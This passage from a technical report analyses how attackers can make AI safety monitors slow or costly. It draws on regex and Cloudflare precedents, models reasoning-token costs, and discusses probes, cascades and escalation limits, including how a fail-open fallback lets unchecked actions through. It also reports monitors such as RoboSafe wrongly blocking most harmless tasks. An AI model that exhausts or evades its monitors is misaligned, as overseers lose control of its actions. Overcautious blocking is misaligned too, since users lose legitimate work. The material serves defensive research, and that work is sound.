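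The drawback is the memory this record takes up. A pattern with 33 states and a text of 20,000 characters have 660,000 combinations, which take up about 80 KB at one bit each. On a busy server, an attacker could try to exhaust the memory instead of the processor. Davis and colleagues reduced the record by keeping only states that more than one arrow leads to, since separate routes can merge only there. This cut memory use for a typical slow pattern to about a tenth. Compressing the record kept memory use constant for 90% of slow patterns. They tested 48,505 slow patterns on texts of increasing length, and in every case the matcher's work grew in proportion to the text's length.

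Storing only some failures is less dependable. Perl has done this since 1999, but only for certain kinds of repetition. Davis and colleagues found that it protected `(a*)*` from exponential growth in running time but not the very similar `(a|a)*`.

Programmers can rewrite a slow pattern without changing the matcher, but they have to find and repair each pattern separately. Kumabe and Uezato examined two published repairs to patterns that shared a basic structure and took cubic time to match by backtracking. One repair reduced this to quadratic time, which may still be slow enough for an attack. The other made linear-time matching possible but changed which texts the pattern accepted.

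### Defences in current engines

Davis and colleagues wrote that no effective defence had been adopted in practice, but that soon began to change. *Linear Matching of JavaScript Regular Expressions* (2023) reports that security concerns have renewed interest in linear-time matchers. Ruby's developers adopted memoisation in 2022, following Davis and colleagues' proposal. Bhuiyan and colleagues examined the standard matchers of nine languages, and their results are below.

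| Language | Defence | On by default? | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rust, Go | State tracking | Yes | Safe |
| JavaScript (Node.js) | Additional state-tracking matcher, 2020 | No | Partial |
| C# (.NET) | Time limit, 2012; additional linear-time matcher, 2022 | No | Partial |
| Ruby | Memoisation and time limit, 2022 | Yes (memoisation) | Partial |
| Java | Limited caching, 2016 | Yes | Partial |
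| Perl | Limited caching and step limits | Yes | Partial |
| PHP | Step limits | Yes | Partial |
| Python | None | – | Not safe |

The time and step limits stop a match that runs too long, but the program may then have no answer.

Bhuiyan and colleagues also compared old and new versions of these matchers, with optional defences switched on, using a sample of 1,000 patterns that an analysis tool had flagged as slow. The matchers that had gained defences had substantially fewer slow matches. Exponential growth disappeared in C# and JavaScript but remained for some patterns in Ruby and Java, and some polynomial growth remained in JavaScript and Java.

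The results for C# and JavaScript are better than many users will get, because developers have to turn those defences on themselves. JavaScript also falls back to its old matcher when a pattern uses features the linear-time matcher doesn't support, and Ruby switches memoisation off for patterns with unsupported features, so adding a single back-reference can remove a program's protection.

### The Cloudflare outage of July 2019

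Cloudflare's web application firewall checks requests against a set of rules before they reach customers' websites. Requests have to wait for this safety check, just as actions have to wait for a monitor that must approve each one. *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019) is the company's own account of how one new rule stopped the service.

The rule was meant to detect cross-site scripting, an attack that plants malicious code in web pages. An engineer released it at 13:42 UTC in a "simulate" mode, which records what a rule would have blocked but lets the traffic through. The servers still had to run the pattern on real requests, which soon exhausted every processor core that handled web traffic on Cloudflare's machines worldwide. Visitors to its customers' sites saw error pages, and traffic fell by about 80%.

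The troublesome part of the pattern amounted to `.*.*=.*`, which looks for an equals sign with anything before and after it. The two repetitions at the start can divide the same text between them in many ways. Graham-Cumming counted 23 steps to match x=x, 33 with two x's after the equals sign, 45 with three and 555 with 20. All four counts equal k² + 7k + 15, where k is the number of x's after the sign. For 20 x's with no equals sign, the matcher took 4,067 steps to rule out a match.

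Kumabe and Uezato describe the core of the pattern as quadratic. Davis and colleagues, who simplified the full rule differently, call it quartic, meaning that doubling the text's length multiplies the work by about 16. Both growth rates are polynomial, so a defence aimed only at exponential patterns could have missed this one.

A few weeks earlier, Cloudflare's engineers had mistakenly removed a protection against excessive processor use by regular expressions while reworking the firewall to use less processor time. The matcher itself had no guaranteed bound on its running time. The test suite sent the firewall many sample requests to see whether it blocked attacks and let harmless traffic through, but it did not check for runaway processor use. None of the samples triggered the new rule's slow behaviour, so the test run took no longer than before.

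Cloudflare normally released new software first to a location used only by employees, then to small groups of customers. It skipped these stages for firewall rules so that it could respond quickly to new threats, and its distribution system delivered the rules worldwide within seconds. The outage also disabled the login system for Cloudflare's internal control panel, which delayed the response.

Staff identified the firewall as the cause at 14:00 and shut it down globally at 14:07, and traffic was back to normal two minutes later. They restored the firewall at 14:52, so Cloudflare carried customers' traffic without it for 45 minutes, though its other protections kept working. In effect, the overloaded firewall had failed closed, and the company then chose to fail open until it had a fix.

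Cloudflare restored the missing processor protection and inspected all 3,868 of its managed firewall rules for similar patterns. It planned to add processor-time measurements to its test suite and, by the end of July, to replace the matcher with either RE2 or Rust's, both of which guarantee their running time. Graham-Cumming considered replacing the matcher the only real solution short of rewriting the pattern to be more specific. A small change to the repetitions kept the step count at 11 however many x's followed the equals sign, but it did not help with a nearly identical pattern that ended in a semicolon. Cloudflare also decided to release rules in stages, like its other software, while keeping the option of an immediate worldwide release during an active attack.

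## Why does a reasoning monitor's cost depend on its input?

The amount of computation a reasoning monitor uses depends on how much it reads and writes. The sender controls the input's length directly and can influence the output's length through the input's content. A short formula gives the computation from the two lengths, but no known formula predicts the output's length from the input's length. Before a check starts, the only firm limit on the output's length is the maximum the operator has set.

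### A formula for total work

Most language models are transformers, which do two kinds of work on each token. They pass it through the model's layers, which takes the same amount of computation wherever the token is in the text. They also relate it to every token up to that point, an operation called attention, so later tokens take more computation. If the first kind of work takes *a* units of computation per token and attention takes *b* units for each token up to and including the current one, the token at position *i* takes *a* + *b*·*i* units.

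A check that reads n tokens and generates T tokens covers positions 1 to n + T. Its total cost is therefore

a(n + T) + b(n + T)(n + T + 1)/2.

The second term comes from the sum 1 + 2 + … + (n + T), the same kind of sum that made hash-collision attacks take quadratic time. It matters more when b is large relative to a. Wisznia, Groba Alonso and colleagues (2026) use the same two coefficients to analyse AI agents in *Think or Remember*. They calculate that in Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, attention takes as much computation as the rest of the work only when a token has 124,000 tokens before it. Only 16 of the model's 64 layers attend to the whole text. If all of them did, the figure would be about 30,000. Over a whole check, the two terms are equal at roughly twice these lengths, because the average token has only half the text before it.

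In some newer designs, the computation per token barely grows with the length of the text. DeepSeek-AI (2026) reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* that lengthening the text 256-fold, from about 4,000 tokens to a million, raises the computation for each generated token by only a quarter. The model uses 8 billion of its parameters to read a token and 16 billion to generate one, so a more exact formula would have separate values of *a* for reading and generating.

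For a check of a few thousand tokens, then, the amount of computation is close to linear in n + T. It grows much more slowly than the n²/2 comparisons in a flooded hash table or the 2ⁿ⁻¹ attempts in a backtracking matcher. Gu and colleagues point out that each generation step takes about the same amount of computation, so an attacker adds work by increasing the number of steps. With a reasoning monitor, T can grow a hundredfold while n stays the same, whereas an attacker on a hash table had to send more keys to create more work.

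The input can also grow over a session. Suppose a monitor rereads an agent's whole transcript before each of 100 actions, and each action adds 1,000 tokens. If the monitor reuses no earlier work, it reads 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 100,000 tokens, or about 5 million. If the server stores its intermediate results, the monitor processes each of the 100,000 tokens only once, though each token still has to attend to all the tokens before it.

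Trimming the transcript does not always reduce the cost. Wisznia and colleagues recalculated the cost of 132 recorded agent runs as if only the latest five blocks of reasoning had been kept. The prompts were 1.6% shorter, but the total cost was about four times that of keeping everything. Each deletion changed the text partway through, so the server had to recompute everything after it.

### Total work and waiting time

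The formula counts operations, and Wisznia and colleagues confirmed such counts exactly on all 648 requests they ran through instrumented serving software. But the number of operations does not directly determine how long a request takes. To process a token, the hardware has to fetch the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) from memory. One fetch serves many tokens at once while the model reads its input, but only one token per request during generation, because each new token depends on the one before it. Servers can share each fetch across many requests by generating their tokens together, but each request still has to generate its own tokens one at a time.

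The table applies the formula to a 2,000-token input, using the ratio of a to b for Qwen3.6-27B. The waiting times are based on illustrative values of 0.1 seconds to read the input and 0.01 seconds per generated token.

| Tokens generated | Total work (in units of a) | Work relative to first row | Waiting time | Wait relative to first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2,220 | 1 | 2.1 s | 1 |
| 2,000 | 4,065 | 1.8 | 20.1 s | 9.6 |
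| 20,000 | 23,952 | 10.8 | 200.1 s | 95 |

A hundredfold increase in output multiplies the work by about 11 but the wait by 95, because reading the input makes up most of the work in a normal check and hardly any of the wait. If each generated token counts as five times as much work as an input token, the top of the range Wisznia and colleagues considered, the work rises by a factor of about 34. The same input can therefore have very different amplification factors for the company paying for the computation and the agent waiting for a verdict.

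When outputs are short, fixed overheads keep time from falling in proportion to the number of tokens. Sai and colleagues built a monitor that reasons in internal numerical states instead of text. It used 22.4 times fewer tokens than GuardReasoner, a monitor that writes out its reasoning, but was only 12.9 times faster. In a similar comparison, *RealGuard* (2026) reports 82 to 167 times fewer reasoning tokens, while the delay for models with 8 billion parameters fell from 792 to 57 milliseconds, a factor of 14. When outputs are very long, these overheads become negligible and the delay grows almost in proportion to T.

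### Why the input's size does not determine T

A model usually picks each token at random from weighted candidates, so the same prompt can produce outputs of very different lengths. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) took 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations and generated 100 responses to each. The lengths were heavy-tailed, meaning extremely long responses were rare but much more common than a bell curve would predict.

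Their explanation uses p, the chance that a response ends at any given token. If p were fixed, the chance of exceeding t tokens would be (1 − p)ᵗ, which shrinks exponentially. But p varies between attempts at the same prompt and is sometimes very small. If the density of p near zero is proportional to pᵅ⁻¹, averaging over p makes the chance of exceeding t tokens proportional to t⁻ᵅ, which shrinks far more slowly. For example, if 1% of responses exceed 1,000 tokens, 0.25% would exceed 2,000 with α = 2, compared with only 0.01% if p were fixed.

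Reasoning can make output length vary more. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) measures this variation in two models on programming tasks, dividing the standard deviation of output length by its mean. The ratio ranged from 0.10 to 0.20 for the model without special training in reasoning, and from 0.07 to 0.46 for the reasoning model. This variation also makes prices hard to predict. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) cites a finding by Chen and colleagues that in about a third of 336 comparisons, the model with the lower listed price per token cost more.

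Servers can still estimate output length. *OUTLETS* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) predicts it from a small helper model that many servers already run to speed up generation. Letting shorter requests go first cut the 99th-percentile delay for short requests (the delay that only 1% of them exceed) by 34.8%. These predictions help schedule ordinary traffic, but they do not limit the length of any single response, and an attacker can look for inputs on which they are wrong.

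The remaining limit is the configured maximum, which operators often set far above normal use. OpenAI recommends that developers who are new to its reasoning models reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output. If a monitor normally writes 200 tokens, a 25,000-token limit allows 125 times as many. Gu and colleagues cite a count of 1,455 public translation models, 1,370 of which allowed 500 to 600 output tokens, well beyond the length of a typical translation.

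### Long reasoning on ordinary inputs

Some variation in T is deliberate, since developers want models to think longer about harder problems. But models also reason at length when it doesn't help. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave models school mathematics questions that lacked a fact needed for the answer. A sensible response would briefly say what is missing or ask for it. The table compares these questions with complete ones from the same source.

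| Model | Mean tokens, complete question | Mean tokens, missing fact | Share of incomplete questions recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (not a reasoning model) | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |

The three reasoning models wrote between 2.4 and 3.9 times as much when a fact was missing, and two of them recognised the problem less often than GPT-4o did. Fan and colleagues found that reasoning models often noticed the gap early but did not commit to that conclusion, and kept rereading the question and guessing what the user meant. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may do better. The result may still matter for safety monitors, which often must judge an action without a relevant fact, such as whether the user owns the files an agent is about to delete.

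*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that reasoning models can write tens or even hundreds of times as much text as other models on trivial problems, for little gain in accuracy, and sometimes reason too little about hard ones. An operator therefore cannot assume that only difficult cases will be slow.

*Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes overthinking, in which the model stays on the task and eventually stops, from unbounded drift, in which it falls into repetition and loses its normal tendency to stop. Overthinking multiplies the computation a response requires, while drift can continue until the output reaches the operator's limit.

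*When Reasoning Goes Astray* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later study by many of the same researchers, notes that runaway reasoning can begin spontaneously, without an attacker. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), which compares models with reasoning on and off, reports a probable case. On one benchmark, a version of Grok 4.20 generated 870,000 tokens with reasoning off, against 48,000 with it on. The likely causes include a missed stop signal or an endless loop. Turning reasoning off therefore usually shortens the output but doesn't guarantee that it will be short.

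### Measured delays in guardrails

In their tests on simulated household robots, Wang and colleagues also timed each monitor separately from the robot's planning and movement. The figures below are averages per episode on harmless tasks, where an episode is one household task from instruction to finish.

| Monitor | How it decides | Mean delay per episode |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Fixed rules | 0.00 s |
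| Llama Guard 3 Vision, EMBGuard | One call to a trained model per check | 0.12–0.60 s |
| RoboGuard | A language model adapts safety rules to the scene | 7.59 s |
| MADRA | Several model instances debate | 9.72 s |
| RoboSafe | A language model reasons about every small action | 22.81 s |

The multi-step designs took at least 12 times as long as the slowest single-call monitor. The input can also affect how many checks a monitor runs. RoboSafe checks each movement separately, so an instruction that leads to a longer plan triggers more checks and a longer total delay, even if each check takes the same time. Episodes took 4.45 times as long overall with RoboSafe attached, even though it wrongly intervened in 91% of the harmless tasks, and stopping an episode shortens it.

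RoboSafe also let through the fewest attacks, 7.24% on average, compared with 80.47% for AgentSpec. An operator who chose only by speed would pick one of the weakest monitors in the test. The delays reflect ordinary use, because nobody designed these tasks to be slow. Each monitor's delay would therefore be the denominator in its amplification factor.

### Measured amplification

Gu and colleagues survey studies of reasoning models that report increases in token use, from about 2.5 times the normal amount to between 50 and 100 times. They also cite evidence that attackers can make guardrails built on language models many times slower.

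These factors are hard to compare because they depend on how much a model normally writes. In one study, costly inputs produced an average of 18,759 tokens, only six to seven times the normal amount, because the models already wrote around 3,000 tokens on ordinary queries. A monitor that normally writes 200 tokens would have a factor of over 90 at the same output length. The study also reports a ratio of 286.7, but this is the output length divided by the length of the attacker's prompt, so it does not measure the increase over normal cost.

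When an input makes the model run until it reaches a token cap, the measured factor by which token use increases depends partly on the cap. If a normal check takes 500 tokens, the same input and model give a factor of 10 with a cap of 5,000 and 100 with a cap of 50,000. Neither figure measures how long the model would have run without a cap, and an operator who sets a different cap should not expect either one.

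Below the cap, the reported factors are only the highest that researchers found, so Gu and colleagues do not call them worst cases. Some may also be too high for other settings. Outside image recognition, few researchers have repeated the experiments, and one attempt to reproduce an influential early study failed.

### When a slow model becomes a failed system

Gu and colleagues identify six conditions that determine whether a slower monitor causes harm, and all six depend on the surrounding system. A threefold slowdown can therefore bring down one service, while a 50-fold slowdown causes no noticeable harm in another.

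The monitor's share of the total time comes first. Suppose an agent's step normally takes L seconds, a fraction f of that time goes to the monitor, and an input slows the monitor by a factor of A. If everything runs in sequence, the whole step slows by a factor of

1 + f(A − 1).

If monitoring takes 2 seconds of a 20-second step, f is 0.1. If the monitor then becomes 50 times slower, the whole step takes only 5.9 times as long, or 118 seconds. Similarly, in a study of driving software, one component slowed by a factor of 454 on average, but the whole camera system slowed by a factor of only 28.

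Whether this matters depends on how much slack the system has. A step with a deadline of D seconds finishes late only if

A > 1 + (D/L − 1)/f.

With a 60-second deadline, the monitor in the example has to become more than 21 times slower before the step is late. If the operator's token cap keeps A below 21 and the time per token stays steady, no input can cause a missed deadline through longer output alone.

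Existing token caps and timeouts end the delay when a check runs slowly, but they may leave the check without a verdict. Gu and colleagues describe a chain of models with several such protections. Under attack, it could either slow from 0.578 to 0.006 inputs per second or discard 96.7% of its data. An operator who recorded only response times could mistake the data loss for a successful defence.

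An input may keep causing delays after the monitor has finished checking it. Checks that arrive while a slow one is running can form a backlog, and long outputs fill the memory where a server keeps its intermediate results, forcing it to interrupt other requests. For such systems, recovery time after an attack stops is more informative than the delay to any one request.

If several agents share a monitor, the delay also affects users who sent nothing unusual. In one test, a small image classifier passed its uncertain cases to a larger shared model, as in a cascade of monitors. An attack made the classifier pass on 99.9% of cases instead of 46.3%, slightly more than doubling the demand on the larger model. Because that model was already running near capacity, the 99th-percentile delay for other users rose by a factor of 2.3 to 12.8, depending on how requests arrived.

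The last condition is what the system does when a result comes late. In a driving simulation, an attack that slowed the tracking of nearby objects led to crashes in about 95% of runs. A car that stopped safely whenever tracking fell behind would have been delayed instead of crashing. With a safety monitor, the outcome likewise depends on whether the system allows actions (fails open) or blocks them (fails closed) when the monitor is late.

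## Can a monitor be built so that no input is especially expensive?

Programmers fixed hash tables by adding a secret key, which makes slow inputs unpredictable, and fixed regular-expression matchers by using an algorithm with a proven limit on its work. Language models have no proven equivalent of the secret key, but they do have an equivalent of the limit on work. A monitor that outputs a single token, or that reads another model's internal activations, does an amount of work that depends on the input's length and hardly at all on its content. On standard moderation tests, such monitors are about as accurate as monitors that reason. The evidence is thinner for complicated policies and for judging an agent's actions, so many operators keep a reasoning monitor behind a faster one, which again allows some inputs to use much more compute than others.

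### Randomising the monitor

Keyed hashing with SipHash keeps the expected work small on any inputs an attacker picks without knowing the key, as long as the attacker cannot tell SipHash's outputs from random numbers.

An operator could similarly randomize a monitor by choosing its model, prompt wording and sampling at random for each check. The equivalent guarantee would be that, for every input, the average number of reasoning tokens the monitor writes, taken over all these random choices, stays close to normal. Nobody has proved this for a language model, even under a cryptographic assumption.

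There are also far fewer models to choose from than hash keys. SipHash has 2¹²⁸ possible keys, and colliding strings prepared for one key are useless against nearly all the others. An operator might have only five suitable models. If an input makes just one of them do 100 times the normal work, the average amplification factor is (100 + 4)/5 = 20.8. If the input affects three of the five, the average is 60.4.

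Inputs that are expensive for one model can be expensive for others too. *GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith et al., 2026) measured this with the image cascade described in the previous section. An attack with full knowledge of the small classifier raised the share of cases passed to the larger model from 46.3% to 99.9%. Images prepared against a different classifier still raised the share to 69.4%, a little under half the increase.

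Gu and colleagues also tested twelve ways of altering images before they reached the small classifier. Four were random, either adding noise or resizing and padding the image by varying amounts. Random resizing lowered the escalated share only to between 91% and 93%, even when the attacker had not prepared for it. Once the attack accounted for the alteration, escalation returned to at least 99.8% with all twelve methods. The strongest alterations also made the small classifier up to 6.1 percentage points less accurate on ordinary images. Randomised prompts might hold up better than randomised images, but operators would have no proof that they could withstand a new attack, just as there was none for the weak keyed hashes that failed in 2012.

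Keeping the choice of model secret seems to offer little protection by itself. In *Persona Guardrail*, Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026) had six AI models attack a monitor that Uber uses for its customer-facing agents, giving the attackers increasing amounts of inside knowledge. Learning which model the monitor ran on gave the attackers no further advantage. The exact list of permitted requests helped them most, although the monitor still blocked over 85% of attacks by the most capable attacker. The attacking models often refused to write attacks, so a determined person might do better.

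Those attacks were meant to cause a wrong verdict rather than a slow one. Even so, the most useful secret was the policy, and an operator cannot replace a policy with a random one, as they could a hash key, because changing the policy changes which requests the monitor should approve.

### Monitors that output one token

The other repair is to replace the engine. In the formula from the previous section, a monitor that outputs one token has T = 1. If the operator limits inputs to N tokens, the total work is at most

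a(N + 1) + b(N + 1)(N + 2)/2,

with a and b as before. This is a worst-case bound. Like linear-time matching, it holds even against an attacker who knows everything about the monitor.

Uber's monitor limits its input to 4,096 tokens and its output to one token, either allow or block. It reads the agent's policy and the message, checking each request before it reaches the agent and each response before it reaches the customer. Because the customer waits for both checks, Pal and colleagues set a target of under 100 milliseconds at the 90th percentile. In a sample of 23,738 production prompts, 2.1% exceeded the input limit. The serving software rejects such prompts before they use any GPU time.

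Pal and colleagues measured the delay on a single processor at loads of 5 to 50 requests per second, excluding network time. The median was 19 to 25 milliseconds and the 90th percentile was 57 to 61, both well within the target. The 99th percentile rose from 77 to 104 milliseconds, crossing 100 at 30 requests per second. The maximum work per request was the same at every load, so the rise came from requests competing for the processor. Limiting the work per request therefore does not by itself limit how long a request waits.

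A fixed maximum does not guarantee a small amplification factor either. About 93% of the input tokens in Uber's traffic belong to instructions and policy text that many requests share, so the server can process that text once and reuse the result. Suppose a typical prompt has 1,000 tokens, 930 of them shared. A normal check then processes 70 new tokens, while one at the 4,096-token limit processes 3,166, about 45 times as many. The delay should grow by less, because the hardware processes tokens in parallel. The operator can also plan capacity for the maximum in advance, which is much harder when the output length can vary.

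Pal and colleagues made the monitor more accurate by rewriting the policy, without adding reasoning. They tested it on 2,000 messages, most of which came from a language model or from templates. With only a general description of the agent, it judged 85.7% correctly. A refined list of permitted requests raised this to 95.9%. The share of unacceptable messages it approved fell from 25.0% to 4.7%, while the share of acceptable ones it blocked stayed just under 4%. Most of the improvement was on harmless requests outside the agent's job, such as asking a banking assistant to book a flight. They did not test the same monitor with reasoning. The monitor also does not inspect the actions an agent takes between the request and the response.

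### Probes that read a model's activations

As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a small formula that turns these numbers into an estimate of whether the text is harmful:

p = σ(w·ψ + c).

Here ψ is the list of activations, w holds one learned weight per activation, c is a learned constant, and σ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. The monitored model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds only the multiplications and the sum.

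Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate monitor with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. By the same method, Gemma itself needs about 54 billion, so the probe adds less than 0.001% to the work. An attacker who makes the monitored model write more also increases the probe's work, but the ratio between the probe's work and the model's stays the same.

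Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic trained a probe to detect conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In training, they averaged its score over 16 consecutive tokens so that one misleading token could not trigger a block. They then tested it on about 7,000 attempts to get information about these weapons from a model. The probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks. It did almost as well as a classifier built on Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 when both were set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifier did, and the people who wrote the attacks were not trying to fool the probe.

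*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites a finding by Youstra and colleagues that probes defend better than language models against attacks written in cipher. A probe can read what the monitored model has worked out internally, whereas a separate monitor has to decode the text itself.

A probe needs access to the model's activations, which companies that rent a model over the internet usually do not have. The operator also has to retrain the probe when the policy changes, as with a classifier.

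### What reasoning monitors detect that the others miss

*RealGuard* compares several kinds of monitor on nine public moderation benchmarks. Each score below is the mean F1 over three tasks: detecting harmful requests, harmful responses and refusals. All four monitors have 8 billion parameters.

| Monitor | How it decides | Mean F1 | Time to verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner | Writes reasoning, then a verdict | 83.95 | 792 ms |
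| Qwen3Guard | Writes a short verdict | 82.82 or 84.50 | 64 ms |
| ThinkGuard | Writes a verdict, then an optional explanation | 78.55 | 38 ms |
| RealGuard | Takes a limited number of internal steps, then writes a verdict | 84.91 | 57 ms |

Qwen3Guard has two scores because its labels can be converted into safe and unsafe either strictly or loosely. It beats GuardReasoner under the loose conversion and loses under the strict one, so the choice of conversion matters more here than the reasoning does.

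RealGuard is a compromise between the two designs. It reasons in internal numerical states and stops when it classifies its reasoning as complete or reaches a fixed maximum number of steps. It averaged 1.6 steps, compared with about 269 reasoning tokens for GuardReasoner. Its training started from GuardReasoner's trained weights, so some of its accuracy may come from earlier training on written reasoning.

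Na, whose matched comparison found no gain from reasoning, also trained a much smaller classifier with 395 million parameters. It scored 82.90 after a single pass over the input, higher than either version of the larger model in that comparison. With only 1% false alarms allowed, the difference was much greater: the classifier caught 44.8% of harmful cases and the reasoning monitor caught 10.1%. The reasoning monitor's confidence was nearly always close to 0 or 1, so it ranked borderline cases poorly and its threshold could not be adjusted much.

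Na also looked for signs of the verdict in the reasoning model's activations as it wrote. Its confidence that the input was harmful was about 0.67 both near the start of the reasoning and just before the verdict. This fits the finding that regenerating the reasoning rarely changes the answer. Na's follow-up, *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), likewise found that a monitor that didn't reason matched one that did when judging responses to text and images.

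These benchmarks mostly involve a single judgement about a short text. Na expects reasoning to help more with policies that take several steps to apply, combine many rules or require looking something up. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) includes a test closer to this, in which each model received several policies at once and had to label the content correctly under all of them.

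| Model | Correct under every policy |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (OpenAI's internal monitor) | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% |

The scores are low partly because one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. For example, a monitor that judged each of ten policies with 93% accuracy, independently of the others, would score 48%. All the models in the table can reason, so the results show the benefit of training on policies but do not isolate the benefit of reasoning. A conventional classifier could not take this test because it cannot read a new policy.

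OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. It recommends reasoning for new or changing harms, subtle subjects and risks with few labelled examples. A reasoning monitor therefore has the clearest advantage when an operator lacks the data or time to train a classifier.

For an agent's actions, the evidence is mixed. In the household-robot tests by Wang and colleagues, RoboSafe missed the fewest attacks but interrupted most harmless tasks. At their best settings, two trained classifiers let through 33% and 40% of attacks on average, while the much slower RoboGuard let through 82%, so a slower check is evidently not always a better one. In Claude Code, the clearest benefit of the reasoning stage was fewer false alarms.

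### The average and worst-case cost of a cascade

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* traces the idea of a cascade to Viola and Jones's 2001 object-detection program, whose first test ruled out most candidates quickly and with little computation. OpenAI does something similar for biology and self-harm, using small classifiers to pick out the relevant content for Safety Reasoner to review.

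If the cheap stage costs c, the expensive stage costs e, and a share p of cases escalates, then

average cost = c + pe, and worst-case cost = c + e.

With c = 1, e = 50 and p = 0.05, the average is 1 + 0.05 × 50 = 3.5. The worst case, an input that always escalates, is 51. This is about 15 times the average and slightly more than the 50 for using only the expensive monitor.

An attacker can raise the total cost without sending most of the requests. If an attacker sends 10% of requests and all of them escalate, while the other 90% escalate at the usual rate of 5%, the overall escalation rate is 14.5% and the average cost per request rises from 3.5 to 8.25.

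The table compares this example with published systems. The units differ between rows, but the ratios are comparable.

| Cascade | Cheap stage | Expensive stage | Usual share escalated | Average | Worst case | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 1 | 50 | 5% | 3.5 | 51 | 14.6 |
| Anthropic, two classifiers | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.3 | 4 | 3.1 |
| Anthropic, probe and classifier | about 0 | 1 | 5.5% | 0.055 | 1 | 18 |
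| Image cascade in *GateDrain* | 1.3 ms | 27.4 ms | 46% | 13.9 ms | 28.7 ms | 2.1 |

When the first stage uses almost no compute, the ratio is about 1/p. The cascades that save the most compute on ordinary traffic therefore let an attacker increase compute use by the largest factor.

High leverage is tolerable if the stage that uses the most computation has a bound on how much it can use. In Anthropic's second cascade, a probe reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier, which scores the text without writing any reasoning. On ordinary traffic, the whole system used 3.5% as much computation as the company's previous classifiers. If every exchange escalated and the exchanges were of average length, it would use about 64% (3.5/0.055) of what the previous classifiers used on ordinary traffic.

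Cunningham and colleagues found that the system that used less compute was also harder to defeat. In about 1,700 hours of testing, attackers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, roughly a quarter of the previous generation's rate. The probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes, so combining their scores worked better than combining two classifiers. But the attackers were trying to get harmful answers, and the tests did not measure how far someone could raise the escalation rate.

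If the second stage reasons, e is no longer a fixed number, and the cascade does not limit how much compute one check can use. Suppose the second stage normally uses 50 units of compute but its token cap allows ten times as much. The worst case then rises from 51 units to 501, or 143 times the average.

### Limits on escalation

An operator can also limit how many cases reach the expensive stage. Gu and colleagues tested such a limit, which they call Bounded Escalation, on the image cascade. It gives each source an allowance of five escalations, refilled at 0.69 per second, and does not try to recognise attacks. A source can therefore escalate at most 5 + 0.69W times in W seconds. When a case exceeds the limit, the system keeps the small classifier's answer.

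An attacker can get around a per-source limit by using many identities. One identity can trigger at most 46 escalations in a minute, but 250 identities can trigger 11,600. The larger classifier in the test could handle only about 2,190 cases a minute. Gu and colleagues therefore added an optional limit of 20 escalations plus 14.95 per second, shared by all users who have not logged in. That allows at most 917 escalations in the first minute, however many identities the attacker creates.

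The simulation had 25 ordinary clients and 25 attackers, and each attacker split its traffic among ten identities. Twelve of the ordinary clients had logged in, so the system gave them priority and reserved half the queue for them. The simulation used measured processing times and left out network delays. The delays below are for ordinary clients' requests that reached the larger classifier.

| Defence | 99th-percentile delay | Legitimate escalations rejected, clients not logged in |
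|---|---|---|
| None | 1,738 ms | 0.8% |
| Limits per source, priority and reserved places | 1,600 ms | 2.8% |
| The same, plus the global limit | 85 ms | 52.1% |

Logged-in clients were well protected even without the global limit, with a 99th-percentile delay of 77 milliseconds. The limit mainly helped clients who were not logged in and whose requests still got through, by rejecting about half of that group's legitimate escalations.

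That figure follows from the request rates. The attackers sent 25 escalations per second and the ordinary clients who had not logged in sent about 6, for a total of 31. The global limit applied to both groups alike and let through about 15 per second, or 48%. The small classifier still answered the rejected requests, but Gu and colleagues estimate that accuracy over all ordinary requests fell from 89.7% without a defence to 85.5%. A higher limit would reject fewer legitimate requests but let the attackers use more of the larger classifier's time.

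This kind of fallback is riskier for a safety monitor. Suppose a global limit kept 52.1% of the cases flagged by Claude Code's single-token filter from reaching the reasoning stage. If the system blocked those cases, as the filter had decided, wrongly blocked actions would rise from 0.4% to about 4.6% of all harmless actions. If the system allowed them, an attacker could use up the limit and then get a dangerous action through without the reasoning stage checking it.

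## Does converting input to a standard form remove the expensive cases?

Converting input to a standard form, which programmers call canonicalisation, removes slow cases that arise because the same thing can be written in several ways. It does not help with colliding hash keys, which are different strings, or with a regular expression that is slow to match plain letters. The amount of computation a reasoning monitor uses depends largely on what its input means, and nobody has a standard form for meaning. Canonicalisation can still help a monitor and the system it protects to read the same text, but the conversion code can itself be slow on some inputs.

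### What counts as a standard form

Canonicalisation starts with a rule for which inputs are equivalent. A function c then converts each input x to an equivalent canonical form c(x), with c(x) = c(y) whenever x and y are equivalent. Since c(x) is equivalent to x, c(c(x)) = c(x). The function is therefore idempotent, which means that applying it again changes nothing.

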